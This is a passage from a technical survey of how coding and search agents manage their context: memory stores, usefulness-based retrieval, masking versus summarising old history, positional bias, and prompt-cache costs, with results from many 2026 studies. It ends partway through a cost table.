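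Notes in a memory store are different because they may record things that exist nowhere else. The agent writes them to a file outside the context, and it or the harness loads them later. Anthropic reports that when Claude played Pokémon, it kept maps, training tallies and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents, then read them after each context reset and carried on. A short set of notes can go into every session in full. Once the store is too large for that, the agent has to search it, and faces the same choice between grep and embeddings that Sen and colleagues tested on old conversations.

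### Relevance and usefulness

All these search methods estimate how well a passage matches a query, but even a perfect match can have no effect on what the agent does. If an agent is about to edit the login code, a second description of the login bug is highly relevant but doesn't help. A one-line rule that a script generates that file and will overwrite any manual edit should change the agent's next step, even though it may share almost no words with the request.

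Guan, Zhao and Deng (2026), in *Decision-Aware Memory Cards*, propose scoring each candidate by its effect on the next action. The candidate can be a file, a test, a rule or an earlier note. They define four quantities by comparing the agent's situation with and without it:

- Δ_act is the chance that the candidate changes the agent's most likely next action.
- Δ_out is the increase in the expected success of the task.
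- N is the chance that the agent succeeds with the candidate and fails without it.
- R is the chance that the candidate misleads the agent.

The score is

s = 0.34 Δ_act + 0.26 N + 0.28 Δ_out − 0.22 R − 0.08 cost,

where cost is the smaller of 1 and (tokens/1,000 + 0.2R). The researchers chose the weights by hand. Running the agent twice for every candidate would be far too expensive, so a second model acts as judge. It reads the task and the candidate, writes down the action it would expect in each case, and estimates the four quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

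Suppose the judge gives the rule about the generated file 0.9 for Δ_act, 0.8 for N, 0.7 for Δ_out and 0.1 for R, and the rule is in a 500-token document. The rule scores about 0.65. A bug description of the same length, with 0.1, 0, 0.05 and 0.1 for the same four terms in that order, scores about −0.02, however well it matches the query. The harness fills the available space with the highest-scoring items and can condense each into a card that lists when to consult it, the evidence, a suggested action, the risk of ignoring it and where it applies.

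The main test used 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. For each bug, Qwen3.6-Plus judged the 50 files that BM25 ranked highest. A correct file came first in 78% of cases, up from 58% with BM25 alone. The share of correct files in the top ten stayed at about 71%, so the judge moved correct files up the list without bringing more of them into the top ten. The test required 2,500 judgments and didn't measure whether an agent then fixed the bug.

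It also isn't clear that asking about the next action caused the improvement. The published comparison doesn't include a run in which the same model ranked the files by relevance alone, and having a capable model read 50 candidates might help whatever question it is asked. A version that estimated the four quantities by formula instead of using a model as judge put a correct file first in only 26% of cases, far below BM25.

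Guan and colleagues also report that on made-up tasks, removing the highest-scoring item reduced F1, a combined measure of how complete and how accurate the selection is, from 0.245 to zero, while removing a random item reduced it only to 0.205. The top item was nearly always correct, and F1 counts correct items, so the result is better evidence about the ranking than about what an agent would do without the item. On the same kind of tasks with less space, plain retrieval chose better than the new score (0.525 against 0.425). In a test on real code, the cards helped more than uncondensed text, but ordinary summaries did better, with 11% simulated success against 6% for the cards. Scoring by usefulness is a sensible idea with one encouraging result on file ranking, but there is no evidence yet that it helps agents finish their work.

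### Supplying code in advance

Text can be useful and still not be worth its price. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, gave coding agents the code they were likely to look for, and measured the effect on searching, cost and bugs fixed. Their software built a package for each bug in four steps:

1. An embedding model ranked the repository's functions by their similarity to the bug report.
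2. The package included the top three functions in full and the locations of the next seven.
3. A second program added related code, such as the definitions that those functions use, up to 1,000 lines or about 14,000 tokens in all.
4. At the agent's first edit, or at turn eight if that came sooner, the harness replaced the package with a list of locations.

The cost measure was U + cC + pO, where U, C and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens. In the main comparison, relative to a fresh input token, a cached token cost a tenth as much (c = 0.1) and an output token cost four times as much (p = 4).

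As intended, the package led agents running on Qwen models to issue 18–34% fewer read and search commands. A package of random code of equal length produced no such drop, so the reduction came from the package's content rather than its length. Yet the runs cost 33–42% more in the main experiments, and 21–95% more across all the models and settings. The share of bugs fixed did not measurably change. It rose by 3.8 points on one set of tasks, where 13 tasks improved and 10 got worse, fell by 1.9 points on another, and stayed the same on 217 fresh tasks. Letting the agent run the repository's tests didn't help it make better use of the package either.

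Reading the package's 14,000 tokens once at full price and seven more times from the cache costs as much as 23,800 fresh tokens, which accounts for the extra cost. Most of that money was wasted, because agents working without the package never opened 80% of the code in it and found another 7% within three commands. Supplying only the top three functions, about 1,200 tokens, gave a third to a half of the reduction in searching, and those runs cost between 12% less and 5% more than runs with no added code. If a harness supplies anything in advance, a few functions or a list of locations seems much better value than a large package.

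Finding the code may not have been the main difficulty. When Yang and colleagues gave agents the true locations of the fix, the success rate rose by only 5.8 points, which was not statistically significant. They also had the model rerank the candidate functions before the run, which made no measurable difference to how much the agent searched or whether it edited the right function. These results are a reason to doubt that the better file ranking in Guan and colleagues' test would lead to many more fixed bugs.

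These results come from fairly small open models, most of them from the Qwen family, with reasoning switched off where possible. Searching fell by only 6% in a different harness, mini-SWE-agent, and did not fall with Google's Gemma 4. Stronger agents may use a package better, or need it even less because they search well on their own, as Codex did with a single book.

Retrieval did help with a different task, in which the agent only had to list up to ten places where the code needed changing. Agents usually named one or two, mostly correctly, and left the other slots empty. Yang and colleagues appended the embedding model's ranking to the finished answer, which added no tokens to the agent's run. On 184 tasks, accuracy at naming the right functions rose from 38.6% to 53.8% with the main model, 12 points above the ranking alone, and two other models gained 20 and 14 points. Some of the gain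 came from filling the empty slots, since adding functions the agent had already looked at gave 9 to 14 points. The embedding model's ranking added about 6 more points for two of the models and less than 2 for the third.

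## Shortening the history by deletion and summary

Retrieval and every later step add text to the context. The harness has to shorten the history it sends the model before the window fills, or sooner if cost matters. It can delete old text, replace it with a summary, or move it somewhere the agent can fetch it from. In most experiments so far, deleting old tool results has worked better than summarising everything, but the size of the benefit varies with the model and the task, and some agents do better with the whole history.

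### Operation, trigger and depth

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, describe a compression policy by three choices. The operation is what the harness does to the text, such as deleting or summarising it. The trigger is the condition that sets it off, usually a limit on tokens. The depth is the share of the text that the operation removes:

D = 1 − target tokens / current tokens.

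If the harness cuts 40,000 tokens to 20,000, D = 1 − 20,000/40,000 = 0.5. Both token counts exclude the system prompt and the task, which the harness keeps word for word.

Agents in everyday use differ on all three. By default, the open-source agent OpenHands replaces the older half of its log with a summary when the log reaches 80 entries. When the context fills half the window, Gemini CLI shortens the tool results and summarises the older 70% of the history. Claude Code waits until the window is almost full, then clears tool results and replaces the whole conversation with a structured summary. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code of Mistral's coding agent that it puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary to preserve the original request. Some harnesses let the model choose when to shorten the history.

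The choices affect one another. A low trigger threshold or a small cut makes the harness compress more often, and each compression may lose information.

### What each operation leaves

Suppose an agent has taken ten steps of 4,000 tokens each. In each step, reasoning and tool calls take 600 tokens and the tool result takes 3,400. The harness has a target of D = 0.5, and a placeholder takes 50 tokens. The rows for deletion and summary follow the rules Satish and colleagues used.

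| Operation | What the model still sees | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Steps 6–10 in full, nothing of steps 1–5 | 20,000 |
| Masking | The reasoning and calls of all ten steps, and the results of steps 7–10 | 19,900 |
| Compaction of everything | A summary of steps 1–10 | Up to 20,000, usually far fewer |
| Compaction of the older part | A summary of steps 1–8, and steps 9 and 10 in full | Up to 18,000 |
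| Masking, then compaction | A summary whose writer never saw the oldest results | Up to 20,000, usually far fewer |
| Outside storage with handles | The same as with masking, plus a handle for reopening each hidden result | Slightly over 19,900 |
| Learned vectors | All ten steps, with vectors in place of some of the words | Depends on the text |

Truncation is the simplest method, but it removes all record of the agent's first five steps. Masking keeps the record of what the agent did and why, and removes only what the tools returned. The context still grows, but more slowly, because each old step takes up about 650 tokens. Compaction can keep the context below a fixed size throughout the run, but it requires an extra model call and loses whatever the summary leaves out.

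With outside storage, the harness saves the full text and leaves a handle in the context, such as a file path or, in the search harness of Zhang and colleagues, a permanent number for each web page. That harness also lets the agent search a stored page for an exact phrase without rereading the page. When its context gets too long, Hermes ends the session and starts a new one from a summary, but keeps the complete old session on disk. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) calls such schemes reversible, because the agent can still recover a detail that drops out of the context. But the agent has to suspect that the detail exists and take a step to fetch it. GPT-5.4 scored low in Codex when it had to open a file to see its search results, which suggests that agents don't always manage this.

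Vectors are a different kind of compression. A model turns every token into a vector before processing it, and a vector need not correspond to any word. Systems such as Gist Tokens, AutoCompressors and ICAE train a model to pack a long passage into a few vectors, known as soft tokens. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* brings the idea to agents and does without the extra training:

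1. The model's early layers read a new tool result in full.
2. For each token, the software checks whether the model's running memory had largely predicted it, and whether that memory still holds it at the end of the result.
3. The software sorts the tokens that pass both checks into groups and averages each group into one vector.
4. The later layers process these vectors together with the remaining tokens, which include the file paths, identifiers and numbers that the software recognised as exact values.

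On long tasks, the compressed agent was about as accurate as the uncompressed one, and sometimes more accurate, with up to 59.84% less attention computation. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers stopped protecting exact values. The method needs access to the model's layers and works only in models that combine attention with a recurrent memory, so a harness that calls a commercial model over the internet can't use it. People also can't read the vectors afterwards to find out what information the agent had.

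### Masking compared with summaries

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested whether summaries are worth their extra model calls. They compared full history, masking and summaries by running SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Masking hid all but the latest ten tool results. The summary method took effect once 31 steps had built up, summarising the oldest 21 and leaving the other ten unchanged. Each later summary incorporated the previous one. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task.

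| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

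Masking halved the cost in four of the five setups. In the fifth, Qwen3-32B with reasoning, the runs were short, so there was little to mask. Agents solved about as many tasks with summaries as with masking, except for Gemini with reasoning, which solved five points fewer with summaries. The paper's table also shows that this Gemini setup did significantly worse with either method than with the full history, contrary to its general conclusion that shortening the history does not significantly reduce accuracy.

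Part of the price difference came from writing the summaries, which took up to 7.2% of the cost of a task. The summaries also seemed to make runs longer. Gemini without reasoning took 52 steps on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

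The right number of results to keep depends on the harness. Applying the ten-result rule to OpenHands badly hurt performance, which recovered only with 58 results. OpenHands leaves failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, while SWE-agent deletes them, so ten results in OpenHands contain less useful information.

A harness that combined the two methods masked old results from the start and summarized the unmasked text only after 43 further steps. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. Its solve rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the full history, a difference of about one task. Starting the summaries after 21 steps instead made the combination more expensive than either method alone. Summaries seem to work best here as a last resort for very long runs.

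### Fewer tokens but longer runs

Satish and colleagues tested a much wider range of policies, 65 in all, over nearly 35,000 runs. They used three open models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 40 from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. They set the main compression trigger low enough that about 85% of uncompressed runs would have reached it, at 13,000 to 21,000 tokens on SWE-bench and 3,000 to 4,000 on Terminal-Bench. The study therefore examines compressing early to save money, rather than compressing because the context window is full.

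With Qwen3.5-35B on SWE-bench, masking solved 53.7% of tasks, compared with 53.0% for the full history. It used 57% as many tokens as the full history, and the runs took 79% as long. A free-form summary of the whole history used 59% as many tokens but solved only 42.0% of tasks.

This differs from the 2025 result, in which summaries did about as well as masking, most likely because Lindenbauer's summaries left the latest ten steps untouched, while this policy summarised everything. With GLM-4.7-Flash, summarising everything lowered success from 41.0% to 28.3%, but summarising only the older steps and keeping recent ones in full left it at 41.3%. The harness also limited the full summaries to 4,096 tokens, although halving 15,000 tokens would allow up to about 7,500.

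On SWE-bench, keeping the recent steps in full improved structured summaries by 6.7 to 8.7 points across all three models, and clearing old tool results before summarising improved them by 7.7 to 9.7 points. Clearing first also made the choice of summarising model matter less. When a small Gemma model replaced Qwen as the summariser, success on 25 tasks fell from 53.3% to 28.0% without clearing, but only from 68.0% to 66.7% with it.

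Results on Terminal-Bench were much worse. With Qwen, 11 of the 12 policies in the main comparison lowered success, by 5 to 13 points, and every policy made the runs slower. Policies that used about a third as many tokens as the full history could still take 20–80% longer. Tool results on Terminal-Bench are large, so the context filled up again soon after each cut. On tasks that both versions solved, truncation fired about nine times per run, compared with fewer than two on SWE-bench. Writing summaries took 28–46% of the time in successful runs, and some agents needed many more calls to finish. Satish and colleagues suspect that a coding agent can recover lost information from the code, while a command-line agent depends more on what it saw earlier.

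Waiting longer before compressing generally helped. On 25 SWE-bench tasks, with depth D held at 0.5, raising Qwen's trigger from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens cut the average number of compressions per run from 4.85 to 1.15. Success with full summaries rose from 50.7% to 62.7%. Increasing D from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered success with truncation from 61.3% to 50.7% but raised it with full summaries from 50.7% to 60.0%. These figures are rough because they come from three attempts at each of the 25 tasks.

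Two methods with similar scores can also solve different tasks. With Qwen, masking followed by a summary solved 52 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, one fewer than the full history. It solved seven tasks that the full history did not, and failed eight that the full history solved. The effect of a rule can also depend on the model. Clearing an old tool result at every step, instead of waiting for the trigger, barely changed success for Qwen and GLM but lowered it by 14.3 points for Devstral.

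Total token use can also understate the benefit of compaction. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested small models with a window of 56,320 tokens. Compaction saved no tokens overall and used 14% more model time, but the agents that had it kept working on tasks that the others had to abandon when the window ran out. Compaction was 13% cheaper per solved task.

### Masking for search agents

Masking might hurt a search agent more than a coding agent, because a search agent can't recover a lost fact from code it has written. Zhang and colleagues tested masking with different models and retrievers (the systems that find pages), hiding all but the latest five tool results. They kept error messages visible so the agent could correct its mistakes. These are some of their results on BrowseComp-Plus.

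| Retriever | Model | Full history | Masking | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (weak) | Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9% | 35.5% | +6.6 | 32.7 |
| AgentIR-4B (strong) | Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| AgentIR-4B | gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| AgentIR-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 57.7 |
| AgentIR-4B | Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |

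With the weak retriever, three of the four models gained between 6 and 7 points and the fourth gained 2.7. The largest gain came from pairing a strong retriever with a mid-level model. Above a baseline of about 70%, gains were small or absent, but the paper's term "collapse" overstates the pattern, since DeepSeek still gained 3.8 points.

Their explanation is that hiding old pages makes each call smaller but leads the agent to spend more turns searching. The extra searches can turn a failure into a success if the right page is available but the agent hadn't found it or had lost it among the others. But if the harness hides evidence the agent had already found, the agent has to search for it again and may not find it. With Qwen3.5-35B, masking fixed about three questions for every one it broke. With gpt-oss-120b, it fixed about as many as it broke, so the average barely changed even though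 many individual results did. The agent used fewer total tokens than before on the questions that masking fixed, and many more on the ones it broke.

The weak retriever limits the gain from deleting old pages because it rarely finds the evidence, however long the agent searches. A very capable model and retriever together gain little because the model was already picking out the right pages. On GAIA, a set of questions that the agents answered from the live web, gpt-oss-120b lost 4.8 points because its old pages were deleted and it made no extra tool calls to find new ones. The same model gained 8 points on xBench-DeepSearch, another live-web test, where its baseline was slightly lower.

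Zhang and colleagues measured attention in three of the pairings to see why hiding most of the text does so little harm. The models gave 53.7% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to tool results, although the results were far longer. Most of the attention to results went to the latest ones. When agents reopened pages, they mostly chose the newest page or the first. A masking rule therefore removes text that the model had mostly stopped using. But the broken questions suggest that an old page sometimes matters a great deal to a particular question, even when average attention to old pages is low.

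### What summaries lose and what they add

A summary can't be safe for every purpose, as *KVMem* (2026) argues. Since a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can lead to the same summary. If a later question depends on the point where they differ, the agent can't answer it from the summary alone. A longer summary reduces the risk but uses up space that compaction was meant to free.

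The more the harness compresses the history, the more information is lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 2,000 facts about drugs into Claude's context and compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. Claude then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and reported that the facts for the other 12 were missing. This is better than giving wrong answers, because an agent can then look up the missing facts.

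In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could still finish tasks after their history was summarised. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped one successful run of each after a quarter, half or three quarters of its steps. One of twelve models then replaced the history with a summary a tenth as long, and the agent carried on. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The agent was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had taken, so it probably failed some tasks because it had too few actions to look things up again.

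Success on search tasks fell from 52.9% to 34.6% when the interruption came later. Success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because by then much of the progress was in the edited files. When Chen and colleagues gave the coding agent the half-finished files with no history or summary, it still completed 66.7% of tasks from the quarter mark and 71.9% from the three-quarter mark. The summaries had therefore added nothing at the quarter mark and about 14 points at the three-quarter mark. When the work is stored outside the context, a summary mainly needs to include what the files don't show, such as failed approaches and remaining tasks.

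Omissions and distortions in summaries led to different failures. Among failed runs, those whose summary left out something important were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Of the runs that stopped too early, 56.7% had a summary that presented a guess as settled, compared with 46.0% of the runs that used up their actions.

Summaries also contain things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. These prompts make the summariser write a plan as well as a record, and the agent can't tell the two apart afterwards. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed sending the movie list as the next step, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

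They checked whether a tool result or the previous summary supported each of 26,881 summary entries from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Support was missing for 3.4% of the identifiers, 67.7% of the open to-dos and 86.1% of the pending user requests. These shares overstate how much was invented, because the judging model leaned towards finding no support. An entry that correctly repeats the user's request also counts as unsupported, because the request isn't one of the accepted sources.

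Min and Chen also traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a particular summary entry. No tool result supported 22 of these entries, and three more contradicted a tool result. An agent presumably follows its summary in successful runs too, so this count alone doesn't show that the entries caused the failures. Removing the unsupported entries is a better test. The researchers had a judging model score each entry and deleted only those without a source. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1–8.9% across two benchmarks and two models. That supports their diagnosis, although the gain at the low end is small.

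### Summarising a summary

On a long run, the harness compacts again and again, and each new summary replaces the previous one. *ConCise* (2026) describes the consequence with information theory. Let Z be the facts that the agent established in round k, and let σₖ, σₖ₊₁ and so on be the successive summaries. If the agent never comes across those facts again, then

I(Z; σₖ) ≥ I(Z; σₖ₊₁) ≥ I(Z; σₖ₊₂) ≥ …,

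where I(Z; σ) is the amount of information that the summary σ holds about Z. In other words, a later summary can't bring back what an earlier one dropped. The paper's alternative is to write a short conclusion after each round and never rewrite it. Old conclusions then stay intact, but the list grows with every round.

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), three successive compactions, each to a sixth of the length, left 36.8% of the original facts, equivalent to losing about 28% of the remaining facts each time. General knowledge was retained best, at 62.0%, and facts about particular events worst, at 31.5%.

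*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a harsher test. The agent saw ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, only once, in a file that the researchers then deleted. Of the summaries that followed, 106 contained none of the facts. Two contained all ten because one of the agent's own text searches had happened to bring them back into the context, but the next compaction removed them again. The agent had no current use for the facts, so there was little reason to include them in a summary. The same is true of a real deadline, or a rule that the user gave at the start, until the agent needs it.

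Shortening the history can do harm beyond losing facts. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld because an agent there can look up earlier information again. At three of four context budgets, summaries did no better than truncation, which keeps the newest steps and drops the rest. Summaries clearly won only at the tightest budget, where agents solved 72.8% of tasks with them and 42.2% with truncation. In Min and Chen's experiments, which used a different model and other AppWorld tasks, agents solved 76.8% of tasks with summaries, 53.2% with truncation and 84.1% with the full history, so truncation isn't a safe substitute for summaries.

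Min and colleagues measured how far the agent's likely next actions under different contexts moved from those with the full history, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.149 when the harness kept recent steps word for word after the old summary, 0.233 when it folded them into a new summary, and 0.289 when it dropped them. By this measure, the new summary kept only about 40% of the influence that the recent steps had when kept word for word. In the steps after a compaction, the agent also made more failed calls and repeated more earlier ones. It solved some tasks only sometimes that it had previously solved reliably, a change that a single run per task would not reveal.

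These results agree with the gain that Satish and colleagues measured from keeping recent steps in full. *What to Keep, What to Forget* makes the stronger prediction that errors should grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary influences the next. Three compactions are too few to settle whether this prediction is right. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex warns users after a compaction that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate, so OpenAI evidently expects some loss.

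### Compaction in everyday use

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. Only 7.8% of sessions included a compaction, but they accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. Among sessions with prompts over 100,000 tokens, 22.6% had at least one compaction. Most sessions with a compaction had only one, and the maximum was 40.

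The median compaction started when the context filled 66% of the window and removed 72.8% of the prompt. Compactions clustered near 50%, 65%, 80% and 100% of the window, sometimes even for the same model. Only 6.1% of them removed 90% or more, the depth that Chen and colleagues tested, so their results come from deeper cuts than most Copilot users get. The comparison is approximate because Copilot's percentage counts the whole prompt, including the parts that never change.

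Compaction also makes users wait. The median compaction took about 22% of the time the agent spent handling a user's message. The data contain no prompts or code, so they can't show how often agents made mistakes after compaction.

*TraceLab* (2026), which covers a smaller collection of sessions, found compactions in 4.5% of 2,676 Claude sessions and 18.4% of 1,589 Codex sessions. The difference is consistent with Codex's shorter context window. It counted only drops of at least 64,000 tokens, so it missed smaller compactions. Sessions with any compaction had 3.7 on average, compared with 1.7 in Copilot. Repeated summaries are therefore common in the longest sessions, and each one usually invalidates most of the agent's prompt cache.

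## Ordering the context and the cost of changing it

The position of a text in the context matters for two reasons. A model may use the text less reliably in some positions than in others, and a prompt cache can reuse only what comes before the first change. Position now has little effect on reliability in large models, at least when the task is to find a single passage, but the cache limit can double the cost of a run.

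### The U-shaped curve

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the classic study of position, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the document came first or last and lower in between. With GPT-3.5, moving the document to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

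*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces the U to the structure of these models. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens have many more routes through the model's layers to the end of the prompt than later tokens do. The last token has a direct route, because each layer passes on its input along with what it computes. Text in the middle has neither advantage. Chowdhury found the same U in untrained networks and in networks after standard training. But the theory describes only how strongly each position can influence the output, and a model may still answer correctly from a passage with weak influence.

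The position of the right document mostly has little effect on newer models' accuracy. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 20 documents, five positions for the right one and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 to 2.7 points for the four largest, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Most models still did slightly better when the right document was near the start or end than in the middle, but two points is only about ten questions out of 500. In Arabic, three of the four largest models had gaps of 5.5 to 6.3 points. When the two DeepSeek models reasoned before answering, their accuracy was nearly even across positions.

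This was a fairly easy test, because the other 19 documents were a random sample and few of them would have resembled the answer. MRCR provides stronger evidence for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so position could not have lowered its score in that range.

The shape of the curve can also depend on how full the window is. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and measured each input as a share of the window. The U was clearest when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of coming first faded, and models did better the closer the relevant text was to the end. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found the U used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while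 one that used about 100,000 did not find it. The models tested are old, so the halfway point may not apply to current ones.

### Tool results and long lists

Position can matter more when an agent has to find one record in a long tool result or choose several items from a list, as agents often do. *Lost in the Middle* doesn't predict the direction of the effect in these tasks. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) used structured responses of 80,000 tokens, such as lists of flights, and placed the record with the answer at eight different positions. Models did better when the record came later. The variation between positions was 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large.

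In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models choosing which materials to test next favored candidates near the beginning of the list. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw every candidate at once, it chose almost nothing beyond the first 100. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list, though still unevenly. The bias was much weaker when the models saw the candidates in small batches, and a harness could split a long list of files or search results the same way. This failure is easy to miss because an agent gives no sign that it is ignoring the end of a list.

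### Practices that rely on position

The U-shaped curve encouraged developers to put the best evidence at the start and end of the prompt. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested this with real search results. They first confirmed a small U-shaped effect in a controlled setting, where Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the position of the one relevant passage. Then they gave the models a retriever's top five passages in different orders, with the question at the end.

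| Order of the five passages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best first | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| Best last, next to the question | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Random | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Best in the positions the model favours | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Likeliest distractors in the positions it neglects | 70.8% | 75.5% |

No passage order performed significantly differently from a random one, because a good retriever also ranks misleading passages highly. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results included at least one passage that was very likely to draw a wrong answer, and such passages do the most harm in the positions where correct ones help most. Putting the best passage last did at least as well as putting it first in all four models tested, so it is a reasonable default, but better retrieval would help more.

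Another common practice is to put instructions at the end. Anthropic recommends this for long prompts, but McMillan (2026) notes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that no controlled comparison supported the advice. McMillan varied the position of a rule within a 250-line CLAUDE.md file. The rule told Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment, which it never did without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions when the rule was on line 2, 64.0% when it was in the middle and 61.8% when it was on the last line. The differences were not significant, but the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. The file stayed near the front of the context throughout, so the result is little evidence about the effect of moving a rule to the end of the context.

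The amount of code the agent had already written mattered more. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. When the agent wrote components for a dashboard page, compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but another task showed no overall decline. McMillan found this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it. The experiment didn't test repeating a rule late in a session, but the pattern is a reason to try it.

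Some agents already repeat their plan. The model keeps a to-do list, and the harness puts the latest version at the end of the context so that the current goal is always recent. The evidence for this is indirect:

- In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), removing an agent's stored plan, and nothing else, made it abandon the plan at nearly every step. This shows the value of having the plan in the context at all, and even that is uncertain because the agent completed no tasks.
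- In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of three models fell from about 0.6 in the first five turns of a dialogue to about 0.1 after turn 20. It stayed high when a verified summary of the current state replaced the dialogue. The benefit could have come from restating the state or from removing the old turns.
- In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most newer models kept to their goal in a basic test, but most drifted after reading a history in which the agent had switched goals. A reminder placed after such a history might help, which would be worth testing.

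Repeating the plan might plausibly help and adds few tokens, but none of these experiments compares one copy at the front with a fresh copy at the end.

### When removing text pays

The effect of order on cost is much better understood. Yang and colleagues use the same measure here as in their experiments with supplying code in advance:

cost = U + cC + pO,

where U, C and O count uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are prices relative to one uncached input token. If call t has a prompt of Pₜ tokens, and the first Hₜ of them match the previous prompt, then U is the sum of Pₜ − Hₜ over all calls and C is the sum of Hₜ. In the price lists they consulted, c was between 0.025 and 0.1, and p was 5 or 6.

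Cached tokens can make up most of the bill despite their low price because there are so many of them. In 8,058 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. At c = 0.1 and p = 5, cached tokens made up 61% of the bill, compared with 28% for uncached input and 11% for output. Removing old text from the prompt therefore seems likely to save money.

Suppose the harness removes B tokens, S cached tokens come after them, and the run has R calls left.

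1. Each remaining call reads B fewer cached tokens, which saves R · c · B in total.
2. The S tokens after the edit no longer match the cache. The next call pays the full price for them instead of c, which costs an extra (1 − c) · S once.

Removal pays only if

R · c · B > (1 − c) · S.

Yang and colleagues give an example with B = 1,000, S = 5,000 and c = 0.1. Breaking the cache costs 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500, and each later call saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the harness breaks even after 45 calls. If only ten calls remain, it spends 4,500 to save 1,000. At c = 0.025, breaking even would take 195 calls, and with no cache discount (c = 1), any removal saves money from the first call. In the login-bug session, where B was 2,400 and S about 7,800, deleting the source file at c = 0.1 saves money only if at least 30 calls remain.

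Lindenbauer and colleagues' rule of masking all but the latest ten tool results does badly by this measure. From the eleventh result on, every call masks one more old result, which changes the prompt about ten steps from the end. If all steps are equally long, S is at least ten times B, and each removal needs 90 or more further calls to pay for itself, which is more than many runs have.

### What removal cost in practice

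Yang and colleagues tested five ways of shortening the history on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent. Rolling masking is the ten-result rule. Batched masking waits until 20 results have accumulated, then hides the oldest ten together. Break-even masking hides everything except the latest ten results whenever the inequality holds, with R estimated from earlier runs. In reflection, a model goes back over earlier steps and shortens them. The table gives the change in cost at p = 4, compared with leaving the history alone.

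| Method | Qwen3.6-27B, c = 0.1 | c = 1 | Qwen3-Coder, c = 0.1 | c = 1 | Qwen3.8-27B, c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116% | −19% | +87% | −25% | +76% | −24% |
| Batched masking | +5% | −22% | +12% | −4% | −14% | −33% |
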